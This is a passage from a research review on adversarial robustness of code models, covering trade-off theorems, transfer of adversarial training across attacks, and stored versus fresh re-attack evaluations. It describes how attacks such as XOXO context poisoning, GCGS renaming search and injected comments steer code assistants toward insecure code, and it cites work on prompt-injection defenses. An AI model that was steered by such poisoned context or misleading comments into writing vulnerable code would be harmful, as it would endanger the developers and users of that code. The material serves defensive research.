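Their proof uses an artificial task with two classes, $+1$ and $-1$. Each input has one strong feature, which matches the class 95% of the time, and $d$ weak features, which are mostly noise with a slight lean $\eta$ towards the class. Suppose $d$ is 10,000, $\eta$ is 0.03, and the noise in each weak feature has a standard deviation of 1. A single weak feature is nearly useless, but the average of all of them still leans 0.03 towards the class and has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign matches the class more than 99% of the time. An attacker who can shift every feature by 0.06 can make all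 the weak features lean the other way while hardly changing the strong one.

If an input's strong feature points to $+1$ and its weak features point to $-1$, its likely class depends on whether it was attacked. Without an attack, it most likely belongs to class $-1$ and is one of the 5% of inputs whose strong feature is wrong. Under attack, it most likely belongs to class $+1$ and is one of the 95% whose strong feature is right. A classifier can't tell these cases apart, and such inputs are 19 times as common under attack as without one. Tsipras and colleagues used this argument to prove that a classifier with a clean error rate of $\delta$ has an accuracy of at most $19\delta$ under attack, so one with 99% clean accuracy gets at most 19% right under attack. A classifier that uses only the strong feature gets 95% right with or without an attack.

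The trade-off exists because the attacker can overwrite information that appears nowhere else in the input. Code review need not have this problem. A division by the length of an empty list is just as visible after someone renames the variables, so a capable enough reviewer could be both accurate and robust to renaming. Code completion is closer to the artificial task. In the rectangle example from earlier, the comment may be the only evidence of which formula the developer wants. If the attacker can replace that comment, no model can recover the right formula every time, and a model that withstands the attack has to ignore the comment. If the attacker can only add a second comment, the original is still there, but the model has to work out which comment is the developer's.

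Researchers have disputed how widely the theorem applies. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that the attacker in the artificial task does not produce proper adversarial examples, because the altered input can look like a genuine member of the other class. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) argues that the trade-off is not intrinsic to image classification, because images of different classes in the standard test sets are far enough apart for a classifier to be both accurate and robust.

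Two results from October 2026 make the dispute more precise. In *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) studied classifiers flexible enough to draw any boundary between two classes. They proved that training against changes of size $\varepsilon$ moves the best boundary by at most an amount proportional to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, or to $\varepsilon$ if the original boundary is smooth. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that a simplified transformer loses a fixed amount of clean accuracy in some settings, even with unlimited data. The theorems are compatible because the loss can be limited without being zero.

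The reassuring result from Morris and colleagues is hard to use for code because it depends on changes that can be as small as we like, and the smallest possible edit to a program is one token. Changing "minimum" to "maximum" in a comment is a one-token edit, and it should reverse the model's completion.

Adversarial training can also improve performance on clean inputs. Tsipras and colleagues found that it improved accuracy when data were scarce, because the attacked inputs served as extra examples. Something similar may explain why the method-naming network of Ramakrishnan and colleagues scored 37.8 on clean code after adversarial training and 32.3 without it. Theory therefore doesn't settle whether adversarial training helps or hurts performance on clean code, so the effect has to be measured.

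### Training on several attacks at once

When training covers more attacks, improving robustness to one can also reduce robustness to another. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, used the same artificial task with two attackers. One shifts every feature slightly, as before. The other makes a single large change and can flip the strong feature. A classifier can withstand the small shifts by depending on the strong feature, but the flip then defeats it. Averaging the weak features protects against the flip but leaves the classifier vulnerable to the small shifts. Tramèr and Boneh proved that no classifier's average accuracy over the two attacks can exceed that of always guessing the same class.

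They also tested the idea on real images. On small colour photographs, a network trained only against slight changes to every pixel scored 16.4% when the attacker could choose, for each image, between that attack and larger changes concentrated on fewer pixels. Training against both attacks raised the score to 61.1%, about five points below the ceiling of 66.2% had the two not conflicted.

The impossibility result applies only when two attacks together control every useful clue. Attacks on comments and variable names could come close to this in code completion. If the purpose of a missing line appears only in a comment and in the names around it, a model that learns to rely less on the comment has to rely more on the names, so renaming them does more damage. The conflict should be weaker in code review, where neither attack alters the faulty operation.

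A model that resists each of two attacks separately may also fail when they are combined. Tramèr and Boneh trained a handwritten-digit classifier against two attacks: changing pixels, and slightly rotating and shifting the image. Its accuracy was 83.8% when the attacker chose one of the two and 62.6% when the attacker could blend them. The corresponding attack on code would rename a variable and add a comment that relies on the new name.

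Two later papers, *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) and *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025), propose better ways to train jointly against several attack types, but the defender still has to know the types in advance.

### Attacks that nobody trained on

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, tested how well image classifiers resist attacks the defender did not anticipate. They trained 48 classifiers against eight attacks and scored robustness to six they set aside as unforeseen, including simulated fog, simulated snow and warping. A score of 100 roughly matches the best result from training on the test attack itself. A normally trained network averaged 14.0 on the six. The best network trained against a single other attack averaged 50.7, so transfer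 was substantial but far from complete. Adding a second training attack doubled the computation and raised the average only to 50.9.

Training against stronger versions of one attack eventually reduced transfer to others. When Kang and colleagues made the pixel changes in training eight times as large, the network's score on that attack rose from 72.1 to 88.1, but its average on the unforeseen attacks fell from 42.3 to 31.8, a decline that testing on the training attack alone would have missed.

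Kang's figures come from an experiment on images, not a general theorem, so they cannot be applied to code. All of the attacks alter pixels, and a network that learns to depend on broad shapes may gain some protection against many of them. It is less clear what a gibberish comment and a renamed variable have in common. The warning about overtraining applies more readily to code, because a code model can also specialise in the peculiarities of one kind of comment.

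### Why comments need selective trust

In the min-max formula, the loss $L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$ compares the model's output on the edited input with the answer $y$ that was correct before the edit. This assumes that the edit doesn't change the correct answer, which is true of renaming. If a developer changes `total` to `amount`, a completion should use the new name and otherwise do the same thing. Robustness to renaming is therefore a kind of invariance, meaning that the output stays the same when the input changes.

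An added comment should often change the answer. If a developer writes "round to two decimal places" above an unfinished line, the old $y$ is now wrong. A defender who put all short comments into $S$ and kept the old answers would train the model to ignore its user's instructions. The model should follow comments that describe what the developer wants and resist those that would make the code insecure or the verdict wrong.

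Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) showed in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* that image classifiers with too much invariance miss changes that alter the correct answer. They altered handwritten digits until people read them as different digits, while keeping each change within the limits that a defence treated as harmless. One defended network had a mathematical guarantee that 87% of its test answers were correct and would not change within those limits. On the altered digits, its answers matched people's 60% of the time when a program had made the changes and 12% of the time when a person had. The guarantee held, and it caused the errors by keeping the network's answers the same when the correct answers had changed.

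They also proved that fixing this with a better measure of distance between inputs is as hard as the original problem. Demanding invariance to small changes would be safe if the measure always placed inputs with the same correct answer closer together than inputs with different answers, but anyone with such a measure could already classify every input by comparing it with a known example of each class. Similarly, to list exactly which comments a model should ignore, a defender would need to know the right output for every comment, which is what the model is supposed to learn.

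Some comments can't be judged from their text alone. "Callers never pass an empty list" is a false assurance in one repository and a useful fact in another. A reviewer that sees only the function can't tell which, so it needs to inspect the callers or report that the fault occurs only if a caller passes an empty list.

Evidence from outside programming suggests that resisting bad advice is a separate skill from knowing the answer. *Wavering Oracles* (2026) reports that SmolLM3-3B, a small open model, answered 68.5% of questions correctly but gave up every correct answer when given a wrong suggestion. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 95.3% correctly and resisted 95.3% of wrong suggestions. GPT-4o had the best score for updating selectively, despite a lower accuracy of 83.3%. A test that used only attacks would not measure this selectivity, because a model that never changes its answer would resist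 all bad advice but also learn nothing from good advice.

### Three rules that pass the same test

An invented example shows how this affects the evaluation of a defence. Suppose a defender fine-tunes a completion model on INSEC-style comments full of odd tokens, each paired with secure code. The model might learn any of three rules:

- **Odd tokens:** ignore comments that contain odd tokens.
- **All comments:** ignore every comment.
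- **Selective trust:** follow comments unless they would weaken security.

Assume that the model solves 80% of benign tasks when it uses an honest comment and 60% when it ignores it. Assume also that a malicious comment succeeds whenever the model follows it, and that renaming variables fools the model 40% of the time under any rule. The made-up scores are then:

| Test | Odd tokens | All comments | Selective trust |
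|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success: opaque strings (used in training) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Attack success: false assurances in plain English | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Attack success: renamed variables | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Benign tasks solved: plain-English comments | 80% | 60% | 80% |
| Benign tasks solved: comments with emojis or non-Latin text | 60% | 60% | 80% |

All three rules score perfectly on the training attack. Rerunning the same search would not separate them either, as long as it kept producing odd tokens. Adding ordinary benign tasks distinguishes the model that ignores all comments, but the odd-token rule still looks as good as selective trust. Only readable attacks or honest comments with unusual characters separate those two. The renaming test can't distinguish any of the rules, but it shows that even ideal behaviour towards comments does not protect against another family of attacks.

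Training, like the test, cannot distinguish the odd-token rule from a judgement about security, and the rule is probably easier to learn. In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) found this kind of shortcut in chat models fine-tuned to resist prompt injection, the hiding of instructions in text that a model processes. Adding a single word common in attacks, such as "override", to a harmless prompt increased wrongful refusals by up to 50%, while comparable technical words had no such effect.

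The position of text in the prompt also worked as a cue. When Li and colleagues put two harmless exam questions in one prompt, a defended version of Llama 3 refused 6% of the first questions and 90% of the second, while the undefended model refused 4% of the second. The defended model had learned to reject whatever came late in the prompt, because attacks in its training data had often appeared there.

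A defender can make such shortcuts fail during training by including examples that contradict them. The odd-token rule fails on harmful comments in plain English paired with secure code, and on honest comments with emojis paired with code that follows them. Ignoring all comments fails when honest comments supply necessary information.

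## Experiments that train on one attack and test on others

Researchers can measure transfer directly by training copies of a model on different attacks and testing every copy against all of them. Duan, Lin and colleagues (2026) did this with five attacks in *Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models*. All five change the code itself rather than adding or editing comments, so the results apply to injected comments only by analogy.

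### Five attacks and three tasks

The attacks ITGen, BeamAttack and ALERT only rename identifiers. They differ mainly in how they search for a name that makes the model fail. CODA also edits the program's structure. It picks reference programs with a different correct label and borrows structures and names from them.

Duan and colleagues' attack, Strike, uses a language model to rewrite small blocks of the program. It first adds lines that do nothing, then replaces loops and conditions with equivalent ones, then reorders statements that don't depend on each other. If the target model still gives the right answer, Strike then renames identifiers.

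The researchers used CodeBERT, CodeGPT and CodeT5, three small models from 2020 and 2021. In clone detection, the model predicts whether two pieces of code do the same thing. In vulnerability detection, it predicts whether a function contains a security flaw, and in summarisation it describes a function in English.

For each task, Duan and colleagues split the test programs in two. They attacked the first part and added one altered version of each program, with its original correct answer, to the training data. Where an attack had failed, they used the version that came closest to fooling the model. They then fine-tuned the model on this mixture. To test it, they attacked the second part and kept only the attacks that succeeded.

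### Results on clone detection

Clone detection is the only task on which all five attacks ran. Each cell below gives the percentage of attacked programs that the retrained model classified correctly, first for CodeGPT and then for CodeT5.

| Trained on | Tested on Strike | Tested on CODA | Tested on ITGen | Tested on BeamAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strike | 89.8 / 92.2 | 93.6 / 90.9 | 95.9 / 94.2 | 91.7 / 89.1 |
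| CODA | 85.1 / 85.0 | 82.5 / 89.8 | 85.9 / 85.6 | 70.3 / 83.7 |
| ITGen | 71.1 / 79.2 | 72.7 / 70.8 | 69.7 / 93.4 | 70.2 / 95.7 |
| BeamAttack | 75.2 / 82.7 | 75.3 / 88.7 | 81.0 / 97.1 | 71.7 / 90.3 |
| ALERT | 71.0 / 77.1 | 65.9 / 69.1 | 83.5 / 89.9 | 68.3 / 91.2 |

Copies of CodeT5 trained on one renaming attack also held up well against the other two, correctly classifying 92.4% of those attacks' programs on average (including ALERT's test set, which the table leaves out). The same copies averaged 77.9% on programs from CODA and Strike, though training on BeamAttack protected against CODA almost as well as training on CODA did. For CodeGPT, the two averages were much closer, at 76.3% and 71.9%.

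CODA and Strike also rename identifiers, so neither cleanly tests robustness to an unfamiliar attack family. A model that has learned to handle renamed identifiers should resist some of their attacks for that reason alone. Test programs with structural edits and no renaming might have shown a wider gap. Likewise, a model trained on Strike has already seen renamed identifiers, so its high scores on ITGen and BeamAttack show that it withstands new ways of choosing names, not that it withstands a new attack family.

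### The missing control

Duan and colleagues don't say which model they attacked to produce the test sets. They can't have attacked each retrained model, because a model scores zero on a set made up entirely of attacks that fooled it. They say they followed earlier work, including Tian, Chen and Jin's (2023) *Code Difference Guided Adversarial Example Generation for Deep Code Models*, which introduced CODA and measured how many of the original model's failures retraining removed. If Duan and colleagues also attacked the original model, that model would score 0% on every test set.

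The score starts at zero, so no change to the model can lower it. Si and colleagues showed this problem in text classifiers, where retraining with a new random seed was enough to make most stored attacks fail. The experiment did not include a copy of each code model retrained on clean data alone, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from retraining itself.

Retraining does not always have such a large effect. When Tian and colleagues trained GraphCodeBERT, a relative of CodeBERT, on vulnerability examples from an attack called CARROT, it still failed on nearly 88% of the stored CARROT attacks. The difference may be that Si and colleagues trained a new classifier, whereas fine-tuning can leave many of the original model's weaknesses in place. The size of the effect on Duan's models is unknown.

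Comparing differently trained copies of a model is safer than relying on the scores themselves, because every copy had some retraining. CodeT5 classified 90.9% of CODA's programs correctly after training on Strike and 69.1% after training on ALERT, and retraining alone can't explain that 22-point gap. Differences of a few points could still be chance, because some of the test sets must have been small. BeamAttack fooled CodeGPT on only 9.6% of programs, so its set contained fewer than 200 programs if the second part held half of the 4,000 test programs.

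### Why Strike's examples protected best

Strike's lead may come from its wider range of edits, and the CodeT5 results fit this explanation. After training on Strike, CodeT5 averaged 92.0% on the three renaming attacks, about the same as copies trained on one renaming attack and tested on another. Its advantage over these renaming-trained copies was on the attacks that also edit structure.

CodeGPT's results are harder to explain this way. After training on Strike, it averaged 93.0% on the renaming attacks, compared with 76.3% for copies trained on a renaming attack other than the one tested. Training on rearranged loops should not help that much with new variable names. CodeGPT also did worse on ITGen's programs after training on ITGen than after training on any other attack. Some of these training runs may have gone badly, in which case part of Strike's lead on CodeGPT does not come from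 the breadth of its edits.

Strike is also a stronger attack. It fooled the original models on an average of 35.5% of clone-detection programs, compared with 24.6% for CODA and between 14% and 21% for the renaming attacks. Each attack supplied one training example per program, so more of Strike's examples were ones the model had got wrong.

Vulnerability detection helps to separate these explanations because, on that task, Strike and CODA both edit structure and names, and both fooled the models more than 93% of the time. Training on Strike worked better even against CODA. CodeGPT scored 62.8% on CODA's programs after training on Strike and 58.9% after training on CODA; CodeT5 scored 60.7% and 53.3%. Neither the presence of structural edits nor the success rate fully explains the difference. One possible reason is that Strike's edits are more varied, because a language model writes them for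 each program.

A better test would retrain the models on Strike's examples with the structural edits left out. Duan and colleagues removed parts of Strike only to measure how well the reduced attack worked. On CodeBERT, its success rate across the three tasks fell from 77.0% to 63.0% without structural edits and to 28.9% without renaming. Renaming therefore contributed more to the attack's success, but this doesn't show which edits were most useful for training the models.

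### Weaker results on the other tasks

The gains in vulnerability detection were much smaller than in clone detection. On Strike's programs, the three models averaged 68.6% after training on Strike, 55.4% after training on CODA and 50.8% after training on ALERT. With only two labels, random guessing would score about 50%, so the models trained on ALERT did barely better than chance.

The models were poor detectors even on unattacked code, with 64% to 65% accuracy. There is also some doubt about where the data came from. Duan and colleagues say the programs came from Juliet, a collection of C test cases, but their training and test set sizes and CodeBERT's accuracy of 63.76% exactly match the figures Tian and colleagues give for code from two C projects.

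For summarisation, the researchers used BLEU-4, a score from 0 to 100 based on the runs of up to four words that a summary shares with a reference. The retrained models scored about 20 on clean code. On programs altered by Strike, CodeGPT and CodeT5 scored 9.9 and 12.3 after training on Strike, and 9.5 and 10.7 after training on BeamAttack. Training on the attack used in the test did not always give the best score. Against ALERT, the three models averaged 12.9 after training on ALERT and 13.6 after training on either of the other attacks.

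These figures are weak evidence of whether the models understood the attacked code better. An attack on summarisation counted as successful when BLEU-4 fell to zero, and a retrained model can score above zero just by happening to word its summary more like the reference. Still, summarisation is closer to code completion than the other tasks are, because the model generates text instead of choosing a label. The small differences between training sets are therefore a reason not to assume the clone-detection results would hold for completion.

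### Earlier tests across attacks

Tian and colleagues found a similar advantage for broader training in 2023. They trained 15 models across five classification tasks on examples from CARROT, ALERT or CODA. On average, training on CODA removed 62.2% of the failures caused by CARROT, 65.7% of those caused by ALERT and 74.0% of those caused by CODA. Training on ALERT removed 46.6%, 58.9% and 58.2%, respectively, so it worked almost as well against CODA, which edits structure, as against ALERT itself. This experiment also lacked copies of the models retrained on clean data.

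Ramakrishnan and colleagues used a better control in 2020, because they ran their attack separately on every model, including undefended ones. As described earlier, their method-naming network was trained against one edit at a time, and its performance fell much less under five edits than an undefended network's did. The same training helped a second network, code2seq, much less. On one Java dataset, training raised the first network's F1 under a one-edit attack from 17.2 to 32.8, and code2seq's from 19.6 to 27.5. They suspect that code2seq benefits less because it works from paths through a program's syntax tree, and one edit can alter many paths.

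They also varied how training chose the new names and strings. Adding randomly edited programs to the training data raised the first network's score under attack from 17.2 to 21.4. Searching for the most damaging kind of edit, but filling in names at random, raised it to 30.1, and choosing damaging names as well added only 2.7 points. The choice of name mattered more at test time. One edit with a well-chosen name often did more damage than five edits with random names, so the number of edits is a poor measure of an attack's strength.

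### Training on shifted embeddings

In *Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Code Comprehension*, Li, Wu and Zhao (2022) trained models by altering embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens in a language model, instead of altering the programs themselves. Embeddings vary continuously, unlike tokens, so training can follow the slope of the loss to find a small shift that makes the model fail. Plain adversarial training of this kind shifts the embeddings of all tokens. The researchers' method, SPACE, shifts only those of identifiers and applies the same shift wherever a name occurs, just as a real renaming changes every occurrence.

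Plain adversarial training brought small gains. On defect detection, ALERT fooled GraphCodeBERT 77.0% of the time without a defence, 73.5% after plain adversarial training and 65.9% after SPACE. For MHM, another renaming attack, the rates were 55.2%, 52.4% and 44.3%. Both attacks choose names by querying the target model, so these figures are probably a better guide to real resistance than scores on stored attacks. SPACE also raised accuracy on clean code from 64.1% to 66.1%. Its protection carried over from shifted embeddings to real renaming attacks, although ALERT still succeeded about two-thirds of the time.

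Li, Wu and Zhao also tested the models on code search, the task of finding the function that matches an English description. They altered the functions with a mixture of edits, including renaming, that did not depend on any model's weaknesses. The edits lowered GraphCodeBERT's average search score by 6.6 points without a defence, 4.4 after plain adversarial training and 2.1 after SPACE. The test kept all the altered programs, whether or not they fooled the original model, so these figures avoid the selection problem in Duan's experiment.

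### Comparing ways of training

Robustness depends on the training method as well as the choice of attack. A 2023 experiment, summarised in a review by Chen and colleagues, compared five training methods on code summarisation and authorship identification. The methods ranged from mixing attacked examples into the training data, through adversarial fine-tuning, to solving the min-max problem. No way of selecting training examples was best for both tasks. The robustness of models trained with the min-max methods depended on how often new examples were generated, so a defender could gain robustness by spending more time on training.

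Final robustness depended more on examples found by an attack than on examples altered without regard to the model. It also depended strongly on the kinds of edit used to make the examples, so the review recommends covering a variety of edits. Adversarial fine-tuning stopped improving the result after a few passes through the data, so if a fine-tuned model is still vulnerable to a new attack, more training on the same examples is unlikely to help.

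### A detector of machine-written code

An experiment on another task suggests that a wide range of edits is not enough if the attack rarely works. In *Detecting LLM-generated Code with Subtle Modification by Adversarial Training*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2025) built CodeGPTSensor+ to detect machine-written code that people have disguised with small changes. The classifier decides whether a person or a language model wrote a function. Its attack generator, MIST, renames identifiers and makes structural edits, such as turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop. MIST searches for versions that fool the detector while keeping the changes small and the names plausible.

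Adversarial fine-tuning on MIST's examples raised accuracy on Java code altered by MIST from 32.5% to 94.4%, and on Python code from 26.0% to 96.9%. Accuracy on clean code hardly changed. These tests used the same generator as the training, so they don't measure transfer to other attacks.

Yin and colleagues trained separate copies of two detectors on examples from MIST, ALERT, CODA or MOAA (a third renaming attack), then tested each copy on successful attacks from all four. The copies usually did best against the attack they had trained on. Training on MIST also worked well against the others, with 99.3% and 96.1% accuracy on Python programs altered by MOAA. But MIST's method of proposing new names is modelled on MOAA's and uses the same language model, so this test is close to repeating the same search, which is the easiest kind of transfer.

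Copies of CodeGPTSensor trained on ALERT or CODA did worse against MOAA and MIST, even though CODA edits code structure and MOAA does not. CODA had fooled the original detector on only 6.8% of Python programs, compared with 53.6% for MOAA, so most CODA examples contained changes the detector could already handle. The strength of the training attack seems to have mattered more here than its range of edits.

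The test sets have the same weakness as Duan's. Yin and colleagues state that the original detector scores 0% on them by construction, and they include no copy of the detector retrained on clean data. In the papers by Tian, Yin and Duan, the researchers' own attack provided the best training examples overall. This may reflect bias, since they knew their own method best and may have tuned it more carefully than the others. CODA, the best of three attacks in the 2023 paper, was among the weaker sources of training data in the 2025 paper.

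### A filter in front of the model

EP-Shield repairs the input before it reaches the code model and leaves the model unchanged. Mu, Xu and colleagues (2025) built it in *Evaluate-and-Purify* by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, an open code model, on about 50,000 attacked programs that GPT-4 had rated for how natural their names looked, and about 46,000 that GPT-4 had repaired. EP-Shield scores each program from 1 to 5 and, if the score is low, replaces the odd names with sensible ones.

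Mu and colleagues report that EP-Shield had a success rate of over 85% against "unseen attack patterns". This figure covers one attack, RNNS, on one task, vulnerability detection. EP-Shield restored the right answer in 99.5% of cases for CodeBERT, 97.3% for CodeGPT and 87.3% for PLBART, another small code model. RNNS is a renaming attack, and EP-Shield had trained on four other renaming attacks, so the result does not show protection against a new family. On an unfamiliar task, identifying a program's author, the success rate fell to between 69% and 77%.

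Mu and colleagues also tested ordinary adversarial fine-tuning, whose results are more relevant here. The first column shows the results for the four familiar attacks on vulnerability detection.

| Model | Fine-tuning, four familiar attacks | Fine-tuning, RNNS | EP-Shield, RNNS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 92.2% | 73.0% | 99.5% |
| CodeGPT | 88.5% | 66.0% | 97.3% |
| PLBART | 87.5% | 82.4% | 87.3% |

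The fine-tuning probably used examples from those four attacks. If so, its success rate fell by 5 to 22 points against a new attack from the same family. Fine-tuning could also fail against familiar attacks. In clone detection, it succeeded 89.3% of the time for CodeBERT but only 20.8% for CodeGPT, which also gave erratic results in Duan's experiment.

EP-Shield probably did better on RNNS because all these attacks tend to produce strange names. GPT-4's average ratings for the four familiar attacks were between 1.2 and 2.3 out of 5. An attacker who found natural names that still fooled the model would remove this clue. With a threshold of 2, the filter also wrongly flagged between 3.9% and 9.5% of clean programs as attacked.

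### From edited code to injected comments

None of these experiments measures how well training on one style of comment protects against another. Strike instructs the language model not to write comments when it inserts or rewrites code. Yin and colleagues mention altering comments as one way people disguise machine-written code, but MIST does not alter them.

A model can also learn to disregard renaming and structural edits without losing anything useful, but if it disregards comments, it loses the honest ones too. Clone detection and vulnerability detection, as tested here, would not show whether a model had stopped using honest comments. EP-Shield is similarly limited because it works by spotting unnatural names, and a false assurance in plain English can look natural.

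Duan and colleagues' transfer results are also limited to the three older models, because they did not retrain the two newer ones they attacked, StarCoderBase-1B and Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B. Their attack fooled Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on 99.96% of the programs it had classified correctly. None of the retrained models was tested on completing programs that contained comments designed to elicit insecure code.

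By analogy, these results make it plausible that training on INSEC's strings would give some protection against similar strings found by another search. They give less reason to expect protection against fluent false assurances, which are less like the training examples. A researcher could test this by repeating Duan's design with opaque strings, plain instructions and false assurances as the training attacks. The experiment could also include honest comments in the tests and, for comparison, a copy of the model retrained only on clean code.

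## Experiments that attack the retrained model afresh

Duan and colleagues, like most of the researchers discussed so far, scored their retrained models on stored attacks. In *XOXO*, Štorek, Gupta and colleagues (2025) retrained three small code models on code with renamed identifiers and then ran the renaming attack again from the start. It still succeeded at least 87% of the time against each model.

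### How XOXO works

XOXO, short for cross-origin context poisoning, is an attack in which a contributor to a shared project renames something in the code without changing what the program does. A colleague's coding assistant later picks up the renamed code as context, and the new name steers the model towards insecure code. In a demonstration on GitHub Copilot, the researchers renamed a variable from `USE_RAW_QUERIES` to `RAW_QUERIES`. Copilot then wrote a database search open to SQL injection, where it had previously written a safe one. GitHub has since fixed that case.

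Štorek and colleagues built a search called GCGS to find harmful names automatically. It first tries renamings one at a time and records the model's confidence in its answer after each. If none causes an error, the search combines them, starting with those that lowered confidence most. This works because two renamings that each lower confidence tend to lower it further together. Against eight models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, the attack turned correct answers into faulty programs 83.67% of the time on average. On a security benchmark, it turned secure answers into working but vulnerable ones 52.26% of the time.

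### One round of fine-tuning

The researchers tested adversarial fine-tuning on other models and another task. They trained CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and a 110-million-parameter version of CodeT5+ to decide whether a C function contains a security flaw. For each function in the training set, GCGS searched for a renaming that made the model misclassify the function. If it found none, it returned the renaming that left the model least confident in the right answer. The researchers fine-tuned each model on these altered functions mixed with the original training data, then ran GCGS against the fine-tuned model.

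| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after | Queries per attack before | Queries per attack after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 93.18% | 99.35% | 259 | 57 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 94.11% | 99.93% | 229 | 30 |
| CodeT5+ | 97.76% | 87.42% | 177 | 444 |

Fine-tuning seems to have made CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT easier to attack, but Štorek and colleagues warn that this may be chance. The attack success rates from before fine-tuning are averages over five training runs, with standard deviations of about 6 points for these two models, while each rate from after fine-tuning is a single value.

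The fall for CodeT5+ is less likely to be noise, because its five earlier runs had a standard deviation of only 1.12 points. The search also needed 2.5 times as many queries and 2.28 renamed identifiers per function, up from 1.57. CodeT5+ therefore gained some protection, but not much against an attacker who can send a few hundred queries.

### How much the XOXO test shows

This was an easy test of the defence, because the new names came from the same search that had produced its training examples. The defence still failed, so there is little reason to expect the same method to protect against an unfamiliar family of attacks.

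Štorek and colleagues conclude that adversarial fine-tuning is ineffective against XOXO, but their experiment does not support so broad a claim. They did not fine-tune any of the large code generators from their main experiments. In the defence test, the attack renamed identifiers in the function the model had to classify rather than poisoning its context.

The classifiers were also weak. They labelled only about 62% of clean functions correctly when choosing between two labels, so many of their correct answers were probably close calls that a small change could reverse. The same three types of model did much better at clone detection, with clean accuracy between 85% and 97%, and GCGS succeeded less often against the undefended versions, between 64% and 72% of the time. Repeating the defence experiment on clone detection would have been a fairer test of adversarial fine-tuning.

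The researchers tested only one retraining method and ran it once, with a single altered version of each function. More examples, or several rounds of attack and retraining, might work better.

### Why stored attacks make a defence look better

*Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code* (2022), which introduced the ALERT renaming attack, described almost the same training method three years earlier, and it appeared to succeed. The researchers also added one altered version of each training program, using the one the model was least confident about when the attack failed. They then tested the fine-tuned models on stored attacks that had fooled the original models. Across three tasks, accuracy on ALERT's examples rose from 0% to 87.59% for CodeBERT and 92.32% for GraphCodeBERT. On vulnerability detection, the task that Štorek and colleagues used, the two models scored 88.11% and 89.04%.

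Part of the difference from the XOXO result comes from the attacks. In tests by Štorek and colleagues, ALERT fooled undefended CodeBERT 62% of the time on vulnerability detection, and GCGS 93%. But the two kinds of test can also disagree when the attack stays the same, as an invented example shows. Suppose a search can choose among three opaque comments, and a defender fine-tunes a completion model on the worst of them, string A. The vulnerability rates are:

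| Injected comment | Original model | Model fine-tuned on string A |
|---|---|---|
| String A | 90% | 5% |
| String B | 70% | 60% |
| String C | 40% | 75% |

In a fixed-set test that reuses string A, the vulnerability rate falls from 90% to 5%. But a fresh search on the retrained model turns up string C, which still works 75% of the time. String C was not one of the two best attacks on the original model, so storing the best two strings would not have revealed the problem.

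The min-max formula shows why the error runs in this direction. Let $\theta_1$ be the retrained weights and $\delta_0$ the stored edit, which the attacker chose against the original weights. As long as $\delta_0$ belongs to the set $S$ of allowed edits,

$$L(\theta_1,\, x+\delta_0,\, y) \;\le\; \max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta_1,\, x+\delta,\, y)$$

The left side is the loss in a fixed-set test, and the right side is the loss that a perfect re-attack would cause. A real search can miss an edit that the stored set contains, so a careful evaluator runs both tests and counts the attack that causes the larger loss.

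Fixed sets of attacks may also be too easy to show which training examples protect a model better. *Adversarial Attacks on Code Models with Discriminative Graph Patterns* (2023) reports that inserting dead code into training programs, without running a full attack on the model, protected against stored attacks about as well as training on ALERT's tailored examples. But when Ramakrishnan and colleagues ran their attack afresh on the retrained models, tailored examples helped far more than random edits. The two studies used different models and edits, so the test design may not fully explain the difference in results.

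### Both tests on one model

In *Vulnerable Code Search*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran both kinds of test on the same retrained models. They studied code search, in which a model turns a developer's query and each function in a collection into lists of numbers, then ranks the functions by how similar their lists are to the query's. The attack renames identifiers in an irrelevant function so that it ranks highly for a chosen query.

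The researchers fine-tuned CodeT5+ to give matching functions high similarity to a query and attacked functions low similarity. They trained one version only on examples that included these attacks, and a mixed version on ordinary search data as well. The table shows the increase in similarity from each attack, multiplied by 100, and recall@5, the share of clean queries for which the right function was in the top five results.

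| Version of CodeT5+ | Stored attack | Fresh attack | Recall@5 without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 39.90 | – | 88.0% |
| Mixed training | 4.00 | 34.70 | 89.4% |
| Attack-only training | −22.70 | 7.14 | 42.6% |

Mixed training removed 90% of the stored attacks' effect without hurting ordinary search performance, but it removed only 13% of a fresh attack's effect. Attacks borrowed from another search model, OASIS, would not have exposed this weakness either, since their effect fell from 22.25 to 4.42. A held-out attack from a different model can therefore be as misleading a test of robustness as a stored attack from the original model.

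The 13% is approximate because similarity differs from search rank and fine-tuning may have stretched or compressed the whole similarity scale. However, the 4.00 and 34.70 come from the same model and are on the same scale.

The fresh attacks on the mixed version also worked on models that had received no such training. They raised similarity by 29.93 on Nomic-embed-code, a much larger search model, and by 22.61 on the commercial Voyage-code-3. This suggests that most of the weaknesses they exploited were already present in undefended models rather than created by fine-tuning, although the original attack had exploited different ones.

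The model produced by attack-only training withstood a fresh attack fairly well, so not every defence fails a re-attack test. But it found the right function less than half as often as before, which makes it useless as a search tool. Wang and colleagues did not find a version that was both useful and resistant.

### Training for more than one round

Yin and colleagues say that adversarial fine-tuning of code models commonly uses a single round of attacks. In their own version, they attacked a random tenth of the training set and mixed the results with clean examples in a ratio of 30 to 70. In the invented example, a defender who ran one round would stop after training on string A. A defender who ran a second round would attack the retrained model, find string C and train on that too, but string B might still work.

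*MART* (2023), a method for making general language models safer, repeats the cycle of attack and retraining because each update to a model can create new weaknesses. It trains an attacking model alongside the target so that the attacks adapt as the target changes.

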